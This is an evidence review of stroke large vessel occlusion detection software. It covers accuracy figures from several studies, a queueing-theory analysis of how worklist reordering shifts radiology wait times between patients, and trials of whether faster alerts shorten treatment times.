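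Kunst and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence...*, tested two FDA-cleared products, each at a different stroke centre, on consecutive patients for whom staff had called a stroke alarm. They quote suppliers' figures that match those of Rapid LVO for hospital A and ContaCT for hospital B. For blockages in the ICA and M1, sensitivity was 85.3% at hospital A (supplier's figure 97%) and 90.7% at hospital B (supplier's figure 87.8%). The American College of Radiology (2023), whose members took part in the FDA-funded study, described sensitivity in these large arteries as similar to the suppliers' figures. That is true of hospital B, but at hospital A the software missed about 15% of these blockages, compared with the 3% implied by the supplier's figure.

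Sensitivity fell further as Kunst and colleagues added smaller arteries. With M2 included, it was 68.5% at hospital A and 76.4% at hospital B. With all the arteries they examined, including those at the back of the brain, it was just under 60% at both hospitals.

In addition, 79 of 704 scans at hospital A and 20 of 642 at hospital B produced no result. Andersson and colleagues similarly found that Aidoc's product gave no valid output for 7.5% of 3,031 scans. It found 92.8% of the LVOs in the scans it did analyse. If LVOs were equally common in the scans it could not analyse, it found about 86% of all LVOs, which is the figure that matters to patients.

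The best recent evidence comparing two products comes from Good Samaritan Hospital in San Jose, California, where staff tested RapidAI and Viz.ai on the same patients. They started with 1,589 consecutive stroke alarms and kept 1,523 after excluding scans that never reached the software or had problems such as poor contrast. *DUEL Study published in AJNR*, a summary on RapidAI's own website, gives the results. RapidAI found 144 of 147 LVOs (98% sensitivity) and Viz.ai found 108 (73.5%). Specificity was 94% for RapidAI and 91% for Viz.ai. By these figures, about 63% of RapidAI's alerts and 47% of Viz.ai's were true.

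Viz.ai had done much better in *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023), which covered 1,822 scans in a network of hospitals. There it found 93.8% of blockages at the end of the ICA and in M1. The definition of an LVO may explain part of the gap. The San Jose team also counted severe narrowing, through which some dye still passes, and software that looks for an artery ending abruptly could overlook it. The scan protocols and software versions may have differed too. According to Healio (2025), which covered an earlier presentation of the San Jose results, the scans dated from between June 2022 and June 2024, so the versions tested may not be the ones on sale now.

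RapidAI's results also vary. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a review from March 2026, describes a comparison in 50 patients in which RapidAI found 74% of LVOs and Aidoc found 78%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because RapidAI found 98% of LVOs in one hospital and 74% in this group, a buyer has no single sensitivity to write into a contract.

| Study and product | Scans collected | Sensitivity, large arteries | Sensitivity with smaller arteries included | Specificity |
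|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunst and colleagues, hospital A | 704 | 85.3% | 68.5% (M2) | 91.9% |
| Kunst and colleagues, hospital B | 642 | 90.7% | 76.4% (M2) | 97.9% |
| *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography*, Viz LVO | 1,822 | 93.8% | 74.6% (M2) | 91.1% |
| RapidAI, San Jose study, RapidAI | 1,589 | 98% | not given | 94% |
| RapidAI, San Jose study, Viz.ai | 1,589 | 73.5% | not given | 91% |
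| Andersson and colleagues, Aidoc | 3,031 | 92.8% | 81.7% (medium-sized arteries) | 99.6% |

Andersson and colleagues found notably high specificity. The software sent only 11 false alerts, or 3.9 per 1,000 scans, and about 94% of its alerts were true even though only 8% of the scans showed any blockage. When prevalence is low, raising specificity by a few points reduces false alerts far more than raising sensitivity by the same amount.

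Their study also found that the radiologists identified 81.2% of all blockages in their clinical reports, almost the same share as the software, but the two often missed different ones. In 42 scans, the software detected a blockage that the radiologist had missed. Both detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers reread only scans that the software or the report had marked as positive or doubtful, and so did not count blockages that both had missed.

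### Distal blockages and the meaning of "no alert"

*AI Stroke Tools Miss Half of Distal Occlusions* (Yesil, November 2026) summarised a meta-analysis in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* that pooled 31 reports on 15,708 patients. Sensitivity was 91.6% and specificity 92.7% for blockages in the large arteries (ICA and M1), compared with 52.7% and 94.8% for those in the distal branches (M2 and M3). The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for the large arteries and very low for the distal branches, so the title's "half" is a rough figure.

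Other estimates for M2 alone are mostly higher. *Use of artificial intelligence in the management of stroke* describes an earlier meta-analysis that found 64%, and the June 2026 review cites a multicentre evaluation that found 69.2%. The Viz.ai study of 1,822 scans found 49%, and its breakdown helps to explain why the estimates differ. The software detected 58% of blockages near the start of M2 but only 28% of those further along. A study with more blockages near the start of M2 will therefore report a better result, even with the same software.

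The negative likelihood ratio is the number by which the absence of an alert multiplies the odds of a blockage. For M2 and M3 it is 0.50. If a physician thinks there is a 30% chance of a distal blockage, the odds are 3 to 7. Without an alert they halve to 1.5 to 7, which is still a 17.6% chance. For the ICA and M1, the pooled figures give a ratio of about 0.09, so the same 30% would fall to about 4%. The absence of an alert is therefore fairly reassuring about a blockage in the ICA or M1 but leaves considerable doubt about one in M2 or M3.

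The absence of an alert may provide no information about the back of the brain. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, a meta-analysis from April 2026, includes only one study of this region, by Mellander and colleagues. The software in that study missed every blockage there, including those in the basilar artery. There were few cases, and the confidence interval for sensitivity ran up to 20%, but even 20% would be too low to rule out a stroke.

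A negative likelihood ratio applies only to the arteries the product was tested on. In Haq and colleagues' table, one entry for Aidoc's BriefCase is for M1, the entry for Nico.Lab's HALO covers the ICA, M1 and M2, and several others are labelled only "LVO". Kunst and colleagues noted that the supplier's figures at hospital B, which match ContaCT's, did not include the artery segments either. A supplier that leaves M2 out of its test will tend to report a higher sensitivity than one that includes it, even if its software is no better.

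Accuracy also depends on the type of scan. Two products in Haq and colleagues' table detect LVOs on plain CT, with sensitivities of 63.5% and 68.75%. A hospital that uses software for both plain CT and CTA could receive no alert after the plain CT and then an alert after the CTA. Staff need to know that the lack of an alert after the plain CT is only weak evidence against an LVO.

The harm to patients from a missed distal blockage is less certain than how often such misses happen. The strongest recommendation for thrombectomy covers the ICA and M1, where the software works best, and the decision to give the clot-dissolving drug does not depend on an LVO result. Specialists are still debating whether thrombectomy helps when the blockage is further out. *Rethinking Endovascular Therapy for Distal Medium Vessel Occlusions After DISTALS* (Shoirah, 2026) discusses a trial of the Tigertriever 13,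 a device for these arteries. A hospital that treats M2 blockages should count any that the software fails to flag as misses, but one that would never treat an M3 blockage has less reason to pay for software that finds it.

### Figures to request and a local test

A buyer should ask the supplier for:

- sensitivity for each artery segment, with the number of cases and the confidence interval, and a list of the segments the product does not cover
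- specificity in consecutive patients, and false alerts per 1,000 scans
- the share of scans with no result, and whether the supplier counted blockages in those scans as misses
- the prevalence in the test set, the reasons for excluding scans and the number excluded
- results by scanner maker, slice thickness and patient group
- the version of the software tested, and any change since

The FDA's rules call for the labelling to include separate results by imaging equipment and type of lesion, among other details. Accuracy can also change between software versions. Yuba and Iwasaki describe a product for detecting brain bleeds, Accipiolx, whose sensitivity rose from 92% to 97% and specificity from 86% to 93% when the company replaced its algorithm, so the old figures no longer described the product.

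The supplier's answers can narrow the choice of products. The hospital can then test a product on its own patients by having it analyse every stroke CTA for a few months without sending alerts. Andersson and colleagues' design is a good model. Staff compare the software's results with the radiology reports, and a neuroradiologist who doesn't know either result rereads every scan that was positive or doubtful according to either the software or the report.

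The neuroradiologist should also reread a random sample of the scans that both called negative, to estimate how many blockages were missed. This sample has to be fairly large. If 100 such scans contain no blockage, the true rate of missed blockages could still be as high as 3%, which may be more than the prevalence of LVOs in the hospital's scans. With 300 clear scans, the upper limit is about 1%.

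The length of the test depends on how long it takes to collect enough LVOs. If the software finds 45 out of 50, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78 to 97%. Collecting 50 LVOs takes around 500 scans at 10% prevalence and 2,000 at 2.5%. The 500 scans would include 450 without an LVO, enough to measure specificity to within about three percentage points. A small hospital that cannot wait for 50 LVOs could pool its results with those of other hospitals in its network if they use similar scanners and protocols.

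Another option is to run the software on old scans with known LVOs and on a consecutive series without one. The hospital can then put the sensitivity and specificity into the PPV formula with its own prevalence. It should not calculate the PPV directly from these scans, because that would repeat the problem of ContaCT's 50% test set. It also should not take all the positive scans from its thrombectomy records. Those patients had a blockage that somebody noticed and could treat, so the collection would include few distal blockages or difficult cases.

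In either design, staff should count scans without a result separately and also count any LVOs on those scans as misses. Suppose the hospital has 50 patients with an LVO, and the software fails to process four of their scans and finds the LVO in 42 of the other 46. The supplier could fairly report 91% sensitivity (42 of 46), but a specialist who relied on the alerts would be alerted to 84% of the LVOs (42 of 50).

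The hospital should decide what it will accept before anyone sees the results, including the lowest sensitivity for the ICA and M1 and the highest number of false alerts per week. The specialists who will carry the phones should set the false-alert limit as a combined total for all the hospitals they cover.

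## Working out who waits less and who waits longer

A false alert sent to a specialist's phone takes up a few minutes of the specialist's time. If the software reorders the worklist, a false alert also moves one patient's scan ahead of others, so those other patients wait longer. Correct alerts also delay the patients who are moved back, because reordering does not make the radiologist read faster.

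Scientists at the FDA have used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how much less some patients wait and how much longer others do. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) models a reading list with one triage product and one disease. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to several products and diseases.

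### The queueing model

The model treats scans as customers and radiologists as servers. Scans arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each radiologist reads them at an average rate μ, so a reading takes 1/μ on average. With one radiologist, the traffic intensity ρ = λ/μ is the share of time the radiologist is busy. With several radiologists, their combined reading rate replaces μ. As ρ approaches 1, the list of waiting scans grows without limit.

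Without the software, scans fall into two priority classes. The radiologist reads interrupting cases first, such as a scan that an emergency physician wants read at once, and then reads ordinary scans in order of arrival. The software divides the ordinary scans into flagged and unflagged ones, and the radiologist reads every flagged scan before any unflagged one. Interrupting cases still come first. They made little difference to the time saved even when they were half of all scans, probably because they lengthen the other waits about equally with and without the software. The formulas below leave them out.

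Thompson and colleagues also model what happens when a flagged scan arrives while the radiologist is reading an unflagged one. They assume that the radiologist stops, reads the flagged scan and then resumes the first one where they left off. This assumption is the most favourable to the software, and they acknowledge that some radiologists prefer to finish the scan they are reading.

The simplest version comes from Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. It has one radiologist, no interrupting cases and the same average reading time for scans with and without the disease. On average, a new scan finds ρ/(1 − ρ) scans ahead of it, including the one being read. If the radiologist takes scans in order of arrival, the average wait is therefore:

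*wait = (1/μ) × ρ/(1 − ρ)*

With reordering, the waits depend on the share of scans that the software flags, rightly or wrongly:

*p = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)*

Flagged scans keep the radiologist busy for a fraction F = p × ρ of the time. A flagged scan waits only for other flagged scans, so the first formula applies with F in place of ρ:

*flagged wait = (1/μ) × F/(1 − F)*

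An unflagged scan waits for everything already in the list and also for any flagged scan that arrives before its own reading is finished:

*unflagged wait = (1/μ) × [1/((1 − F) × (1 − ρ)) − 1]*

This wait includes any time the scan spends half-read while the radiologist deals with a flagged one. Mastrianni and colleagues give equivalent formulas under a heading for radiologists who do not interrupt their reading, but the formulas apply to those who do.

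### A worked example

Suppose one radiologist takes ten minutes on average to read a scan, and five scans arrive each hour. The radiologist can read six an hour, so ρ = 5/6, or about 0.83. On average, a new scan has five scans ahead of it and waits 50 minutes.

The hospital now adds software with ContaCT's 2018 accuracy (87.8% sensitivity and 89.6% specificity) and lets it reorder the list. One scan in ten shows an LVO. The calculation is:

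- p = 0.878 × 0.1 + 0.104 × 0.9 = 0.1814, so the software flags about 18% of scans
- F = 0.1814 × 0.833 = 0.151
- flagged wait = 10 × 0.151/0.849 = 1.8 minutes
- unflagged wait = 10 × [1/(0.849 × 0.167) − 1] = 60.7 minutes

The software flags 87.8% of the LVOs, and the other 12.2% wait with the unflagged scans. The average wait for an LVO patient is therefore 0.878 × 1.8 + 0.122 × 60.7, or about 9 minutes, which is 41 minutes less than before.

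The table shows the result for 1,000 scans. Its last column uses the standard formulas for a radiologist who always finishes the current scan before starting another.

| Group | Scans | Wait in order of arrival | Wait with reordering and interruption | Wait with reordering, no interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVO, flagged | 88 | 50 min | 1.8 min | 9.8 min |
| LVO, missed | 12 | 50 min | 60.7 min | 58.9 min |
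| No LVO, flagged | 94 | 50 min | 1.8 min | 9.8 min |
| No LVO, unflagged | 806 | 50 min | 60.7 min | 58.9 min |
| All LVOs | 100 | 50 min | 9.0 min | 15.8 min |
| All scans | 1,000 | 50 min | 50 min | 50 min |

The last row is a check on the arithmetic, because reordering doesn't change the total waiting time when all scans take equally long to read. The 100 LVO patients each wait 41 minutes less, and the 900 others wait an average of about four and a half minutes longer. For most patients without an LVO, that is probably a fair exchange.

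The 12 patients whose LVO the software missed wait almost 11 minutes longer than they would have without it. Thompson and colleagues measure a product by the average wait of all patients with the disease, and an average of 9 minutes does not show this group's delay. *Evaluation of Computed-Aided Triage (CADt) Devices Using Queueing Theory*, an earlier FDA poster by Thompson, Samuelson and colleagues, does define the delay per unflagged patient separately. A hospital should ask for both the average wait of patients with the disease and the delay per unflagged patient.

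False alerts cause more than half of the extra wait for patients with a missed LVO. If the software had the same sensitivity but never raised a false alert, these patients would wait 4.7 minutes longer than without the software, instead of 10.7. Lowering the flagging threshold to give 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity would reduce the average wait for all LVO patients to about 6 minutes, but those with a missed LVO would wait almost 18 minutes longer than without the software.

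### How far to trust the example

Several assumptions in the example favour the software. One is that a stroke CTA joins the back of an ordinary list, although most hospitals mark such scans as urgent. Another is that the software flags a scan the moment it arrives, whereas ContaCT took a median of 5.6 minutes.

The example also assumes that the software can analyse every scan in the list and that a radiologist can resume an interrupted reading without losing time. Scans arrive at the same average rate all day. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few very long ones. Thompson and colleagues chose that distribution for simplicity and say it still needs to be checked against clinical data.

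They also tested what happens when scans with and without the disease take different amounts of time to read. The software saves more time if scans without the disease take longer, because the flagged scans then skip ahead of longer reads. The reverse seems more likely for LVOs, since the radiologist has to document the finding and phone someone. In that case the saving would be somewhat smaller.

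The model's strictest assumption is that radiologists always read flagged scans first. When Thomas O'Neill's group in Texas measured automatic reordering for brain bleeds, flagged scans waited about 12 minutes and unflagged ones about 15. The model would predict a much wider gap in a busy department. Perhaps the queue in Texas was usually short, or the radiologists did not always take the scan at the top. The worked example is best read as an upper limit on how much reordering could change waiting times in a department like the one described.

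### Quiet departments and additional radiologists

Reordering can only save time that patients would otherwise spend waiting. The next table uses the same single radiologist, ten-minute readings and accuracy as the worked example, and changes only the number of scans arriving.

| Scans per hour | Traffic intensity | Wait in order of arrival | Average LVO wait with reordering | Extra wait for a missed LVO |
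|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 5 min | 1.3 min | 1.0 min |
| 3 | 0.50 | 10 min | 2.3 min | 2.0 min |
| 4 | 0.67 | 20 min | 4.2 min | 4.1 min |
| 5 | 0.83 | 50 min | 9.0 min | 10.7 min |
| 5.5 | 0.92 | 110 min | 18.1 min | 23.9 min |

At two scans an hour, the saving is less than four minutes. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the average wait of five minutes is shorter than ContaCT's median time to produce a result, so the radiologist would often open the scan before the software had finished. In the busiest department, LVO patients save an hour and a half on average, but the penalty for a missed LVO is also largest there.

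Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern with slightly different figures. They used the average accuracy of 82 FDA-cleared triage products for all kinds of disease, 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity, and again assumed ten-minute readings and 10% prevalence. With one radiologist and a traffic intensity of 0.8, triage saved 36 minutes per patient with the disease. Their text also gives "about an hour", but their summary plot and formulas both give 36 minutes. Prevalence had little effect on the saving.

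They then estimate how the time saved affects patients' outcomes. Pooled trial data linked every 15 minutes of earlier treatment to less disability in 3.9% of stroke patients. Assuming a linear relationship, they associate a saving of about 40 minutes with less disability in roughly 11%. The estimate also assumes that each minute saved in the reading list brings thrombectomy forward by a minute. If the patient then waits for a helicopter or for the thrombectomy team to arrive, much of the gain could disappear.

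Additional radiologists also reduce the time the software can save. Suppose the hospital in the worked example has two radiologists sharing one list and twice as many scans, so that each is as busy as before. If they read scans in order of arrival, the average wait is about 23 minutes, because a scan can go to whichever radiologist is free first. Reordering lowers the average for LVO patients to about 4 minutes, a saving of 19 minutes instead of 41.

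If the second radiologist joins and the number of scans stays at five an hour, the average wait for all patients falls from 50 minutes to about 2, without any software. That is shorter than the 9 minutes that LVO patients wait when one radiologist reads a reordered list, and nobody waits longer as a result. A radiologist costs far more than a software licence, and a small hospital may be unable to recruit one for the night shift. But where long waits occur at predictable hours, moving an existing radiologist to those hours may achieve more than reordering the list.

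### Patients with other diseases

A radiologist's list also contains patients with urgent conditions that the software does not look for. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled a list in which 30% of scans were CTAs and 70% were plain head CTs. One product searched the CTAs for LVOs, but no software looked for the subdural bleeds (between the brain and its outer covering) that some of the patients with plain CTs had. The model had one radiologist, 30-minute readings and a traffic intensity of 0.8.

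The LVO software delayed patients with subdural bleeding more when it was set to raise alerts more readily. At the setting that saved the most time for LVO patients, with a false-positive rate of about 20%, patients with a subdural bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the software. At the highest false-positive rates, they waited about 50 minutes longer, and the software saved less time for LVO patients because true cases queued behind false alerts.

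Products on the market raise fewer false alerts than either of those settings. The 12 cleared LVO products that the researchers identified had an average sensitivity of 92.4% and an average specificity of 91.4%. Using those values in the formulas above, a patient with a subdural bleed would wait about 7 minutes more, on top of an average wait of two hours, and an LVO patient would wait about 109 minutes less.

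At the same traffic intensity, every wait in the model is proportional to the reading time, so ten-minute readings would cut these waits from 7, 15 and 50 minutes to about 2, 5 and 17. The time saved per LVO patient was always greater than the delay per patient with a subdural bleed, but LVO patients made up less than 4% of the list, so many more people were delayed than helped.

With a second product that looked for subdural bleeding, patients with that condition waited less than they would with no product, rather than longer, and LVO patients were barely affected. Patients whose condition neither product looked for waited longer. Mastrianni and colleagues also tested the effect on patients with subarachnoid bleeding (bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain, often from a burst aneurysm). With both products running at average accuracy, the formulas give these patients an extra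 wait of about 24 minutes, more than three times the delay from the LVO product alone.

This result probably overstates the danger to patients with subarachnoid bleeding. The researchers had no separate accuracy figures for subdural bleeding, so they used the average for products that detect bleeding inside the skull in general. Such products should also flag many subarachnoid bleeds. The problem remains for any urgent condition that no installed product detects.

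A hospital with several products also has to decide how to order their alerts. It can put all flagged scans in one group and read them in order of arrival, or rank the diseases and read suspected LVOs before suspected bleeds. Ranking saved more time for LVO patients and slightly less for those with subdural bleeding. It made almost no difference to patients with subarachnoid bleeding, who came last either way.

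The FDA scientists have released their software for free. QuCAD handles one product and one disease and always assumes that radiologists interrupt their reading. Multi-QuCAD, which the FDA added to its catalogue of regulatory science tools in May 2026, handles several products and diseases and can also model radiologists who finish their current scan first. The user enters the arrival rate, reading times, number of radiologists, prevalence of each disease, and sensitivity and specificity of each product. The program then simulates patients moving through the same list with and without the products.

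The FDA tested multi-QuCAD by comparing its simulations with the formulas in four scenarios, the largest with nine diseases and four products. Their agreement shows that the program calculates correctly, but not that real radiologists behave as the model assumes. Mastrianni and colleagues report that an earlier study validated the single-product version with hospital data, and acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the multi-product version this way. A hospital can start by entering its own figures without any triage product and checking whether the predicted wait matches the times in its RIS. If it doesn't, the predicted time savings are unlikely to be right either.

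### The regulator's reasoning in 2018

If the software misses a patient's LVO, an alert for someone else may delay the review of that patient's scan. The FDA's decision summary authorising ContaCT, as transcribed by Innolitics, calls the risk of such delays minor, yet it also concludes that a false negative carries "no risk compared to standard of care for the patient".

Both statements can be true of ContaCT, which does not change the radiologist's list. In the worked example, a patient with a missed LVO would still wait 50 minutes. The list changes only if the specialist phones the radiologist and asks for an immediate reading. That request makes the scan an interrupting case, and everyone behind it waits a little longer.

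A false negative leaves a scan's wait unchanged only if the software sends messages without reordering the reading list. If the software reorders the list, a missed LVO waits longer to be read, by almost 11 minutes in the example and by 24 minutes in the busiest department in the table.

The legal category that the FDA created for ContaCT does not separate products that only flag scans from products that reorder the queue. Under the FDA classification order, a product in the category "does not remove cases from a reading queue", but this does not rule out reordering, since a scan that drops from third place to fifth is still in the queue. Thompson and colleagues, writing as FDA scientists, describe products in the category as either flagging scans or moving them up the list.

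Radiologists can also produce the same effect manually. Innolitics describes a later stroke product that removes no scans from the queue but sends notifications that radiologists use to decide which scan to read first. If they follow the notifications consistently, unflagged scans wait as long as they would with automatic reordering.

The FDA addresses the risk mainly through testing and labelling. Its rules require suppliers to show that triage is effective, for example through faster review of prioritised images. They do not specifically require suppliers to show how much longer the unflagged scans wait, so a hospital that wants this figure will have to request it or measure it.

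For LVOs, there is little reason to accept the longer waits that reordering causes for other patients. In the worked example, a specialist who relies on the radiologist's call hears about an LVO after 60 minutes on average, 50 for the wait and ten for the reading. Reordering shortens that to about 19 minutes, even if the software's analysis is instant. If the software instead messages the specialist directly, the average is about 14 minutes, assuming that a message takes 7.3 minutes, ContaCT's average in its FDA test, and that missed cases still take 60. The specialist has to notice the message and open the images, but no other patient's scan moves down the list.

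## Testing whether faster alerts help patients

To show that faster alerts help patients, researchers have to follow them until the groin puncture, and preferably until three months later, to see how well they have recovered. Most researchers have compared a hospital's patients before and after it adopted the software, a method that tends to make any new product look better than it is.

### Hospitals that were improving anyway

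Door-to-groin time counts towards a US hospital's certification as a stroke centre, so hospitals keep working to shorten it. Dutch hospitals have also worked to shorten it. *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy* (Janssen, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,633 thrombectomy patients at 14 hospitals in the Netherlands. For patients who came straight to one of these hospitals, the median door-to-groin time fell from 112 minutes in 2014 to 82 in 2017. The researchers asked the hospitals about 20 possible improvements, including written protocols and the choice of anaesthetic but not LVO detection software.

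A hospital that bought software while its treatment times were already falling could easily credit the software with the improvement. Suppose door-to-groin time falls by one minute a month for unrelated reasons. The average for the 12 months after installation will then be 12 minutes lower than the average for the 12 months before, even if the software has no effect.

Hospitals also tend to change several things at once. AuntMinnie's *Viz.ai highlights study results presented at ISC 2026* (2026) describes a Californian hospital that cut its door-in-door-out time, the time a patient spends there before leaving for a larger centre, from 202 to 113 minutes. The hospital had combined Viz.ai's platform with standard transfer protocols and a partnership with a larger stroke centre, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

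An interrupted time series, a more careful version of the method, shows whether times were already falling before the software arrived and whether they dropped when it did. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used it in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* to study an HCA Healthcare stroke centre in Florida that installed Viz LVO in July 2020. Among 222 thrombectomy patients, the median door-to-groin time fell from 109 to 75 minutes, and the share treated within 90 minutes rose from 26.5% to 68.1%. Times showed no significant trend in the two years before installation or the two years after, but they dropped between the two periods.

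The flat trend makes gradual improvement an unlikely explanation, but something else could have changed that same summer, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. The patients may also have differed, because the share of ischemic stroke patients who had thrombectomy rose from 11.2% to 18.1%. The share who died or went to hospice care was similar, at 29.4% before and 25.9% after. One of the study's six authors works for Viz.ai.

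### The Houston trial

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, dealt with these problems by introducing alerts at different times in different centres, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. They studied Viz.ai's software at four stroke centres of one hospital group around Houston, Texas, from January 2021 to February 2022. All four began without alerts. One switched them on after about four months, and the others followed at intervals of about six weeks.

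| Period | Centre A | Centre B | Centre C | Academic centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four months | off | off | off | off |
| Next six weeks | on | off | off | off |
| Next six weeks | on | on | off | off |
| Next six weeks | on | on | on | off |
| Remaining months | on | on | on | on |

In this cluster-randomised trial, the researchers chose at random the order in which whole hospitals got the software, except that the academic centre went last because its many trainees needed more time to prepare. They had ruled out randomising individual patients because staff who were unsure whether an alert would come might have made dangerous mistakes. They were also reluctant to withhold the software for long. Medicare, the US public insurer, had granted hospitals an additional payment for using it in 2021, before this trial had produced any results.

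In the middle three periods, some hospitals had alerts while others were still waiting for the software. If times had been falling everywhere, they would have fallen at the waiting hospitals too. But patients without alerts were still treated earlier in the study, on average, than patients with them, so the analysis also needs to adjust for the date.

From the first day, all four centres sent the CTAs of emergency patients with a suspected stroke to Viz.ai's servers. The alerts, phone images and patient chats stayed off until each centre's starting date, which gave technicians time to fix transmission faults without influencing care. Viz.ai representatives met each centre's team every week and held two days of on-site training shortly before the start. Hospitals with less support from the supplier may benefit less from the software.

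The trial included 243 patients who arrived at the emergency department and had thrombectomy, 140 before their hospital's alerts were in regular use and 103 after. The median door-to-groin time was 100 minutes before and 88 after. Adjusted for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Most of it, 9.8 minutes, came after the first CT scan began, when the software could make a difference. The time to the clot-dissolving drug did not change significantly, which is expected because giving the drug does not depend on finding an LVO.

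When the researchers also adjusted for the date, the estimate stayed almost the same at 11.3 minutes, but the confidence interval widened to 0.5–22.1 minutes. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software saved some time, but much weaker evidence of how much. Times showed no trend within the periods with or without alerts, which counts against a general improvement over time. But with only four hospitals, an unrelated change at one of them could have shifted the result.

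### Deaths and disability in Houston

Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients (31%) to 13 of 103 (13%). Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not clearly explain the drop, but noted that the later group had fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer harmful brain bleeds after the procedure. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The 11.2 minutes saved are unlikely to explain the fall in Houston's death rate. Based on the pooled trial data behind Thompson and colleagues' estimates, saving that much time would mean less disability for about three patients in a hundred, whereas the death rate fell by more than 18 percentage points. Chance and differences between the two groups of patients are more plausible explanations, and a hospital should not expect a similar fall.

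The result for disability is inconclusive. After 90 days, 32% of patients in the earlier group and 42% in the later group could look after themselves without help. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, and its confidence interval, from 0.42 to 4.0, is compatible with both substantial harm and a large benefit. The unadjusted comparison gave a p-value of 0.47. A ten-point gap between groups of 140 and 103 would normally give a value near 0.1, so the 90-day results were probably missing for many patients.

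Even with complete data, the trial would have been far too small. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 4,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in independence from 35% to 38%. Stroke researchers have run trials on that scale. *Infarct volume versus NIHSS score for ischemic and bleeding risk stratification* uses data on 14,949 patients from GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a cluster-randomised trial that tested a clinical decision support system for ischemic stroke, not LVO alerts. In August 2026, when Karlsson and colleagues in Sweden compared their results with earlier work on LVO software, Houston was the only randomised trial they cited.

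### What Houston did not measure

The Houston hospitals introduced alerts, images on staff phones and a group chat at the same time, and staff knew that colleagues could now see when each patient's scan had raised an alarm. People often work faster when others can watch. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite a study in which patients received the clot-dissolving drug sooner after the hospital began sending treatment times to staff pagers, and they accept that a similar effect may have contributed to their own result.

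The trial also counted only patients who had thrombectomy, so its results leave out false alerts and patients who went untreated because nobody noticed their LVO. The results therefore provide little evidence about the burden of false alerts and none about whether more of the right patients were treated. The trial excluded people who had their stroke while already in hospital and everyone transferred from a hospital that does not perform thrombectomy.

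### Transfers between hospitals

Patients who need a transfer may benefit more from faster alerts because they spend more time waiting. In *AI-based software to support mechanical thrombectomy transfer decision*, Koszarska, Kotlińska and colleagues studied 95 patients from five small Polish hospitals that could not send images electronically. The median door-in-door-out time was 104 minutes, and nearly half of that passed between the CTA and the decision to treat. Software could shorten that interval, but the researchers ran it only on old scans and did not measure whether it saved time.

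Several US groups have reported shorter times for transferred patients with Viz LVO. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) summarises these studies and their weaknesses. Matsoukas and colleagues found that the time from the CTA at the first hospital to the groin puncture was 146 minutes with the software and 234 without it. Elijovich and colleagues found a gain for transferred patients but none for those who came directly, though their software group had more M1 blockages, so the patients were not fully comparable. Morey and colleagues found that the thrombectomy team heard about patients significantly sooner but did not start the groin puncture significantly sooner.

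Karlsson and colleagues studied all 970 eligible thrombectomy patients over three years at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg, which serves six referring hospitals. In June 2022 the whole region began using Brainomix 360 Stroke, which checks scans for bleeding, early damage and blocked arteries and maps blood flow. The median time from the first CT to the groin puncture, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 47 minutes to 36 in the first year and 35 in the second. For patients from the referring hospitals it fell from 120 to 99 minutes. For those who came directly to Sahlgrenska it did not change significantly overall, although it fell slightly during working hours. Disability at 90 days did not improve measurably in the region as a whole.

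This before-and-after study had no comparison region. Karlsson and colleagues report that the region studied had finished its other major reorganisations before the study began, which makes the results more convincing than those of most such studies.

The main result in Catalonia was negative. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) tested the Methinks Stroke Suite at two hospitals where a neurologist in Barcelona already assessed patients by video and could see their scans at once. The software looks for LVOs on both plain CTs and CTAs, and the researchers hoped that a positive plain CT would let the neurologist request a transfer without waiting for a CTA. Among the 265 transferred patients studied, the median time from arrival to the request was 59 minutes before the hospitals added the software and 61 minutes after, and the adjusted difference was not significant.

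The same patients did reach groin puncture about 31 minutes sooner, but the software was probably not the reason. Over the same period, the share of patients who had a CTA at the first hospital rose from 28% to 81%, apparently because local radiology departments could offer more of these scans. The share who needed another scan in Barcelona fell from 79% to 42%, which saved time on arrival.

### Is it the algorithm or the messaging?

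Olive-Gadea and colleagues suggest that the gains in earlier studies may have come partly from the communication platforms sold with the software. Their own hospitals already had such a platform, so the software's main addition was the algorithm.

In the Dutch registry, Janssen and colleagues found that transferred patients had their groin puncture about 8 minutes sooner after reaching the thrombectomy hospital (95% confidence interval 3 to 11) when referring hospitals could send it scans through a cloud service. The estimate allows for the general downward trend. A saving of roughly this size is therefore possible without any detection software. The three-minute difference between this and Houston's 11 minutes cannot be credited to the algorithm, because the Houston patients were not transferred and had a longer door-to-groin time to begin with.

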